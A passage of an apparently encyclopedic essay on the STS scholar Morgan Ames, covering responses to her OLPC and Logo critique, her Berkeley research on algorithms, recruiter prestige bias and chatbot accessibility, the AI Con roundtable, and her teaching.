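In their own account, *History of Logo* (2020), Logo's developers Solomon, Harvey and colleagues blame misunderstandings on all sides, including over-optimistic claims for the language. Early Logo researchers watched small numbers of children closely to improve the language and the teaching, while education researchers expected control groups and test scores. In November 1982, Cynthia Solomon, one of Logo's inventors, visited the school where Pea was working. The teachers had attended a three-week workshop, the class was using three versions of Logo on two types of computer, and one handout contained errors that some of the children noticed.

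These are good reasons not to judge well-taught Logo by Pea's results. But Solomon and colleagues also accept the Edinburgh finding, and conclude that schools need to invest heavily in preparing teachers. That is close to Ames's position and far from Papert's talk of learning "without being taught". Mark Miller, one of Solomon's colleagues, recalls an unpublished pilot in which one teacher taught only Logo, while another also discussed how to apply its problem-solving methods to essays and puzzles. Only the second teacher's pupils got better at puzzles. Miller never repeated the study with enough children to be sure, but it also suggests that the teaching mattered.

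Solomon and colleagues disagree with Ames more clearly about the hackers. Ames emphasises the hackers' individualism and hostility to authority, while Solomon and colleagues remember a collaborative group whose attitude was "I can do this, and so can you". Brian Harvey recalls that when he reported a fault in the laboratory's text editor as a new student, he was told to fix it himself, which he found both terrifying and exhilarating. Ames could use the same story to show how much such a culture suited people who were already confident.

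Later constructionists have conceded part of her case. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of *Designing Constructionist Futures*, Holbert, Berland and Kafai admit that early constructionist writing focused on the individual and effectively ignored the social and cultural side of learning. They now define constructionism as learning by making something for and with other people. They also defend Papert's respect for children as creators. They count the spread of coding in schools and the more than 30 million users of Scratch, a descendant of Logo, among the movement's successes, although these figures don't measure how much the users learn.

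Holbert and colleagues also read Papert more kindly than Ames does. Papert often compared learning mathematics to learning French by living in France. Ames objects that he left out the French people who talk to a child and correct its mistakes. Holbert and colleagues include those people by describing his imagined "Mathland" as a whole community whose language and culture are mathematical. Yasmin Kafai, one of the three, helped to develop Scratch and endorsed *The Charisma Machine* as required reading for enthusiasts of educational technology.

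### Railways, radio and hindsight

Ames draws on historians of technology to show that OLPC's promises had precedents. Nineteenth-century Americans expected the railway to abolish distance, end manual labour and bring prosperity wherever it went. It cost far more money and killed far more people than they had anticipated, but it kept its appeal for some time. In the 1920s people expected radio to educate the masses and stop politicians from stirring up mobs. Young amateurs who built their own sets, the "Radio Boys", became heroes of the period, much as hackers did later. By the 1930s businesses and governments had taken over most of the airwaves.

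The comparison supports Ames's claim that people attach similar hopes to one technology after another. But railways and radio did change the world, which complicates the comparison. She acknowledges this and cites the communications scholar Vincent Mosco, who argues that a technology has its full effect only once people stop marvelling at it and make it part of ordinary life. In 2015 she suggested that the XO might now begin to show lasting effects on its users. The ten-year results from Peru have since given little support to that suggestion.

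It is harder to see how anyone could have recognised the XO's charisma in 2005. Ames looks for a gap between a project's ideals and what happens in practice, and for supporters who cling to the ideals anyway. That gap is visible only after at least some results are in. She suggests that history can help people spot new cases sooner, but a promise that has been made before can still come true.

How supporters treat evidence is probably a better early sign. McCray quotes Negroponte telling countries that wanted to try a few thousand laptops first to go "to the back of the line". A reasonable supporter of the XO could have wanted a trial and said beforehand what result would count against the laptop. This tests the supporters more than the machine, which is appropriate because the theory is about belief.

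The theory is better at explaining why people keep believing in a technology than why projects built around it fail. Charisma can contribute to failure, by leading designers to overlook children unlike themselves and by distorting how reformers raise money. Ames describes a trap in which reformers must promise dramatic change to get funding, and later must either admit that they fell short or pretend that they succeeded. Either way, the funders consider the project finished. Paraguay Educa's trouble in paying for repairs and trainers closely fits this pattern.

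However, Uruguay's steadily funded programme showed that money was not the whole problem. OLPC could also have been wrong about how children learn even if nobody had found its laptop charismatic. *Fixations, Charismatic technologies and the perennial enthusiasm of techno-solutionism* (del Nido, 2021) reviews Ames's book alongside Christo Sims's *Disruptive Fixation*, a study of a technology-centred school in Manhattan. The pairing suits Ames's theory well, since the theory is best at explaining the "perennial enthusiasm" in the review's title.

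Ames wants people to notice the beliefs they are acting on, so that they can judge whether those beliefs serve their purposes. She says repeatedly that she isn't trying to prove charisma wrong. Charisma can give people direction and carry them through setbacks, and she cites the computer scientist Rob Kling's view that faith in machines helped hold the United States together during the Depression. Charisma also made the work coherent for OLPC's contributors and gave them a reason to push back against doubters.

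Ames favours what the education historians David Tyack and Larry Cuban call "tinkering" in schools, meaning small changes that teachers adapt to local conditions. Chalkboards and cheap paper had large and lasting effects on classrooms, while educational film and radio mostly disappointed their promoters. Ames recognises that this advice is difficult to follow, because even realistic reforms often struggle to win public support unless someone presents them as revolutionary.

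### Reviewers

The book won several prizes, and some of its most enthusiastic readers work in computing. Guzdial wrote in *Developing Computational Solutions With Humility* that it had influenced his thinking more than any other book he had read in the previous couple of years. Amy J. Ko responded with what she called an "autobiographical synopsis", and Jeremy Roschelle posed the question "Charisma that Fails to Disrupt?" in the title of his review.

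McCray praised the book for giving readers an exceptionally clear understanding of technology hype, but had two reservations. One was about the "social imaginary", Ames's term for a shared vision that helps define a group, as the technically precocious boy did for many programmers. McCray found the word too passive for a project in which people designed hardware, lobbied governments and promoted a radical view of education. The objection has some force, since Ames describes projects on Henry Jenkins's blog as riding the wave of such visions unless they actively resist them. But her chapters on designing the XO and bringing it to Paraguay largely describe the work people did, so the objection applies more to the term than to her account.

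McCray's other reservation, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, is that Ames leaves out the Appropriate Technology movement of the 1960s and 1970s, which promoted cheap, maintainable tools that suited local conditions. He sees OLPC as an odd revival of these ideals, combined with the aim of making poor countries more modern. Including the movement would probably have strengthened Ames's argument, because it was a well-known alternative, decades before OLPC, in which designers began with local conditions and upkeep.

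## Research, teaching and public views on algorithms and AI at Berkeley

Ames had attributed OLPC's appeal to beliefs common among programmers well beyond the project, so studying those beliefs across the technology industry was a natural next step. She dates the start of her project on Silicon Valley's shared visions, or "social imaginaries", to 2017.

Ames borrows a framework from the political scientist James C. Scott, whose book *Seeing Like a State* describes how governments simplify a society to manage it. A map or a census records a few standard facts and leaves out most of what local people know. Scott argues that governments that rely on such a narrow view end up with weak civil societies and authoritarian rule. Ames asks whether technology companies do something similar when they turn people's lives into machine-readable data. The comparison works best where people have little choice.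 A job applicant has no say over the software an employer uses, but people can usually leave a social network, unlike a census.

The four papers she lists under this project date from 2015 to 2018. "Worship, Faith, and Evangelism" (2015), written with Daniela Rosner and Ingrid Erickson, uses religion to understand engineers' ideology. In "Making or Making Do?" (2018), she and eight colleagues challenged the mythology around making and hacking. Ames says her next book will compare the "origin stories" that different generations of programmers tell about how they started. The book follows up a finding from her OLPC research that programmers who thought of themselves as self-taught had all had help.

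### Minecraft and the equity agenda

In Paraguay, the few children who became keen programmers had relatives who encouraged them. Ames and Jenna Burrell studied a similar problem in the United States, looking at Minecraft, a video game in which players build a world out of blocks. Their CSCW 2017 paper is about "connected learning", the idea that young people learn best when their interests are connected to their friendships and to school or work. Supporters of connected learning hope it will help children from poorer families catch up, which is the "equity agenda" in the paper's title.

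Ames and Burrell approached this through microsociology, the close study of how people deal with each other face to face. An earlier workshop paper of theirs, from 2016, had race and class in its title. The method suits the question because two children can own the same game and get very different things out of it if only one has a friend who plays or a parent who can fix the connection. The two would look the same in a survey of computer ownership. As in Caacupé, though, this method cannot show how common a pattern is.

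From 2015 to 2018, Ames helped to organise and teach a Minecraft summer camp in Richmond, a city just north of Berkeley with large working-class and immigrant communities. In 2016 she also helped to run an after-school coding workshop for girls at a Richmond high school.

### Algorithms as history and culture

In December 2016 Ames's research centre, CSTMS, and Berkeley's data science institute held a two-day conference called "Algorithms in Culture". Ames defines an algorithm as a set of rules that directs the behaviour of machines or people, which is looser than the usual definition of a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. The word comes from the name of al-Khwarizmi, a ninth-century scholar. Ames wanted researchers in the new field of "algorithm studies" to examine what people mean by the word, what work goes into making something computable, and what it is like to live with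 the results.

Ames wrote the introduction, "Deconstructing the Algorithmic Sublime", to a 2018 special issue of the journal *Big Data & Society*. In aesthetics, the "sublime" is awe mixed with terror. Ames argues that much public talk about algorithms encourages this feeling, and that it gets in the way of clear thought. Someone who regards an algorithm as an unstoppable force, whether wonderful or dreadful, is unlikely to ask who commissioned it or who could switch it off. The contributors to the issue try to direct attention to the people who define and use algorithms, and to the institutions those people work in.

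This is easiest to accept when somebody wrote the rule. If a welfare office denies a benefit to anyone with savings above a certain amount, an official chose that amount. It is harder to accept with machine learning, where engineers choose the data and the goal but training produces the detailed rules, and the engineers may be unable to explain a particular decision. They are still responsible for deploying the system. But some of the unease Ames wants to dispel comes from a real gap in understanding, and studying the institution around the system will not close that gap.

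*Algorithmic Modernity* (2023), which Ames edited with Massimo Mazzotti, traces the history of algorithms back to 1500. The book probably grew out of another Berkeley conference, held in May 2017, on the long history of algorithmic thinking in mathematics. Its essays range from Newton's development of calculus to the economics of the New Deal and the precursors of today's "deep learning" systems. In describing the book, Ames objects to people presenting algorithms as neutral and obvious, "without context and without history". The contributors treat the algorithm as a tool for calculating, an ideal of good knowledge, and a figure of speech used to persuade.

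A history of this kind can show that people once had to argue for methods that now seem natural, but it doesn't by itself show that an algorithm is unfair. Long division, for example, has a history and gives everyone the same answer. The case against neutrality is much stronger for algorithms that sort people, because somebody has to decide what counts as a good borrower or a good employee before any calculation can start. A researcher has to study a particular system in use to show that such a decision did harm.

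### Recruiters and prestige

Austin Biehl, Daniela Perez, Jessica Ingle and Ames studied hiring for software jobs in "Prestige and Prejudice", which they presented at CHI 2025. According to Araújo, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) in *Constructive Patterns for Human-Centered Tech Hiring*, the four researchers investigated how recruiters use prestige as a shortcut for filtering candidates, often perpetuating social inequities. Biehl and colleagues attribute the problem in their subtitle to the interplay between recruiters' work and algorithms.

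The two could reinforce each other. In a hypothetical case, a recruiter's search returns 500 engineers, but she only has time to read about 30 profiles, so she opens the ones that list a famous university or employer. If the software learns from which profiles recruiters open, it will rank similar people higher next time, and an equally good engineer from a little-known college will fall further down the list. Because money and contacts help people get into famous universities, the software ends up favouring richer families even though nobody told it to.

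Recruiters could fairly reply that prestige is informative, because a demanding employer has already tested the person. Research on how recruiters work can explain why they use this shortcut, but an experiment would better measure how much it harms the people it excludes. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, varying the names to suggest that the applicant was Black or white. A researcher could vary the university in the same way.

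The problem also predates chatbots. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of generative AI in recruiting, reviewed commercial hiring software and found AI features at every stage up to the final offer. The most common feature was searching and filtering databases of candidates, which such products already did before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A company that banned chatbots from hiring could therefore still have recruiters choosing from a list that software had ranked.

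Applicants seldom see any of this. Araújo and colleagues interviewed 22 Brazilians early in their software careers, who had together gone through more than 470 online hiring processes, and asked what made a process good. The interviewees valued transparent advertisements and specific feedback, among other practices, but a person whom a recruiter never finds in a search gets no feedback.

### Answers that are too long to read

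Most of Ames's recent papers are collaborations that focus on people designers tend to overlook. Two from 2024 offer "playbooks", one on account settings that work for LGBTQ+ users and the other on how teenagers' encounters with misinformation relate to what they consider harmful online. "Too Long to Read?" (2026), a short paper with Gyuyeon Jung, Seo Yeon Lee and Jaeyeon Lee, is about people with attention difficulties who use chatbots.

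The project page *AI accessibility research* appears to describe the same study, since the conference and subject match. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, tend to give long, dense answers. Developers usually respond by training the model to write less or by telling users to ask better questions. The researchers changed only how the answer appeared on the screen.

They used a 12-item questionnaire on attention, working memory, planning and visual processing to recruit ten people, and did not require a medical diagnosis. Each participant tried two prototypes on realistic tasks during a 45- to 60-minute interview. The first prototype broke the answer into chunks and let the user switch back to the original. The second showed a brief version first and let the user expand any part of it. The researchers then coded the interviews and grouped the codes into themes.

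Seven of the ten described the tool as an accessibility aid without being prompted. They compared it with things like captions, which let people use something they otherwise couldn't, and did not think of it as a convenience. The format they wanted depended on the task. Seven preferred the restructured version for step-by-step material such as a study plan, but nine wanted to keep the original for writing, research and text they meant to copy elsewhere. A chatbot that simply gave shorter answers would have suited them only some of the time.

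These numbers are weak evidence. The ten participants were all university students or staff, and even in a random sample of that size, seven out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about a third to over nine-tenths. The interviews recorded what participants liked, and people tend to be kind about a prototype when its designers are present. Nobody tested whether participants understood or remembered more. The researchers want to try the tool with younger, older and non-native readers, and to follow users for several weeks.

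Like the OLPC research, the study describes a technology that suits a particular kind of user. OLPC built its laptop for a boy who would happily take it apart, and a chatbot that answers every question with several screens of text suits a patient reader with a good memory. The chatbot's problem, at least, may be easy to fix.

### Charisma and generative AI

Ames has published only one sentence about generative AI as a charismatic technology. On her research page, she says she is examining how people use such promises to "secure resources and foreclose resistance", and whom the promises overlook. On this view, promising enormous benefits helps a company raise money and makes people who object seem to be obstructing progress. Ames also asked who was overlooked by the promises made about the XO, which assumed one kind of child.

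Ames has not yet published results from this research programme. The only work she lists below the statement is *The Charisma Machine*, which came out three years before ChatGPT. She lists "Prestige and Prejudice" under her algorithms project, and "Too Long to Read?" is a design study that does not address why people believe in AI. She has published her theory and her evidence about a laptop, but no study yet applying that theory to generative AI with new evidence. In the statement, she takes no position on whether AI could escape human control or threaten human survival.

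### The *AI Con* roundtable

On 2 October 2025, CSTMS held a public discussion of *The AI Con*, a book by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. According to Data & Society's *Challenging AI Hype and Tech Industry Power*, Hanna directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute and also lectures at Berkeley's School of Information, where Ames teaches. New Books Network's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, "The AI Con"* describes a podcast in which the two discuss how powerful companies shape what the public hears about AI and obscure its limits and social harms.

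The fullest account of the event is *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event* by the Berkeley economist Brad DeLong (2025), who was in the audience. It lists Ames as one of six participants, with Mazzotti, Hanna, Khari Johnson, Tamara Kneese and Timnit Gebru, but doesn't attribute any remark to her or describe her role. Her name on the programme shows that she took part, but not that she shares Hanna's or Gebru's opinions.

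DeLong came away frustrated with the panel as a whole. He largely agreed with the speakers that the boom was delusional, but he thought there was "a huge hole at the center of the panel discussion" because they were clear about what AI is not and said almost nothing about what it is. He recalled a couple of mentions of "synthetic text extrusion machines" and a suggestion that people replace "AI" with "matrix manipulations" and see how that changes their thinking. DeLong liked the suggestion but did not think it explained what AI is.

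DeLong wanted an answer because he was trying to explain why sensible people had come to expect a digital god within ten years. Others were committing hundreds of billions of dollars, and he noted that Mark Zuckerberg had gone within two months from a cautious strategy to planning to spend more than anyone else. DeLong himself was struck that statistical methods, some of them old, could produce such convincing language, and he suspected that these people were responding to something real. He did not see how anyone could make sense of the hype or its persistence until someone could say what they were responding to.

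The objection matters for Ames's research programme, whoever it was aimed at. Her account of OLPC is persuasive because she knew in detail what the XO laptop could do, including how many laptops it took to overload the network, and could compare this with what people believed about the machine. A study of AI's charisma needs the same kind of knowledge, but AI systems change much faster than the XO did.

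### Teaching

Ames's next course, "AI and Society", should at least cover DeLong's question. She is to teach it in spring 2027 as a joint offering of STS and history, and students will need no technical background. The topics include how AI systems work, who built them, how they draw on older ideas about intelligence and labour, and what happens when people start to use them. Students will also learn to assess claims about what AI can do and how risky it is. One of the course's questions, about the stories people tell about AI and the "cultural work" those stories do, is close to her research on charisma. Ames devised the syllabus with colleagues in history and is creating the lectures and assignments.

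Ames has taught data ethics since autumn 2017 in her online course "Behind the Data: Humans and Values", which covers what can go wrong when data is collected, stored, analysed and used. Students study recorded material in advance and use the live class for discussion. They consider privacy, discrimination and the duty to warn people of a danger, with cases from criminal justice, health, employment and other fields, and compare technical, legal and market remedies. She re-recorded the material in 2021–22 and adds new cases every semester. The course is an elective in the online master's programme, so students can earn a data science degree without taking it.

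From 2021 to spring 2026 Ames also taught "Social Issues of Information", a required course for Berkeley's master's students in information management. Usually 60 to 90 people took it each year, many of them heading for jobs in the industry she studies. She extended it from half a semester to a full one. Her ideas are more likely to have reached people who build AI products through this class than through her papers on algorithms.

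### If the technology works

A theory of misplaced belief is harder to apply to generative AI than to OLPC, whose XO laptop fell far short of its promises and never had results like those of recent AI models. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes on its page for a November 2026 seminar, *Adam Becker and Jon Evans Book Talk*, that models have improved rapidly over the past year at carrying out research tasks on their own and may be able to automate parts of AI research.

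People also use these systems without a government handing them out. *AI accessibility research* describes language models as default tools for learning, research and office work, whereas most pupils in Caacupé hardly touched their laptops. Negroponte refused to run pilots, while researchers constantly test AI models on public benchmarks. An investor who has seen the scores rise and expects them to keep rising may be wrong, but is reasoning from evidence, so charisma isn't needed to explain the expectation.

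The theory can still explain the step from a capable machine to a better society. Uruguay is the most useful comparison because its laptops mostly worked but did little for learning. A school system could likewise buy AI tutors that answer every question correctly and still see little improvement in learning. If officials then refused to run a trial, or ignored the results of one, they would be acting much like OLPC's supporters.

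Promises can shut out resistance even when they are true. Railways did transform the countries that built them, but people living beside the line still had reasons to object. Showing that an AI system does a job well doesn't answer a worker who opposes it because of what it will do to her job. Someone who tells her the change is inevitable may be making a sound forecast about competition or avoiding an argument. To tell which, Ames would need to examine actual decisions and see whether the people making them ever considered saying no.

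Funding is harder to attribute, because companies can raise vast sums on exaggerated promises or on products that customers pay for, and most AI companies have some of both. Cases where funding continued after a product disappointed its users would help separate the two. *Resume-ing Control* suggests where to look. Software firms sell AI that scores or conducts job interviews, but the people the researchers interviewed did not mention using either feature. That may only reflect who was in the sample, or it could be a small version of the XO's "view source" button, which was admired but unused.

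The same test should apply to sceptics. A critic who decided in 2023 that language models were useless and has not looked at the evidence since is also holding on to a belief because it is comfortable.
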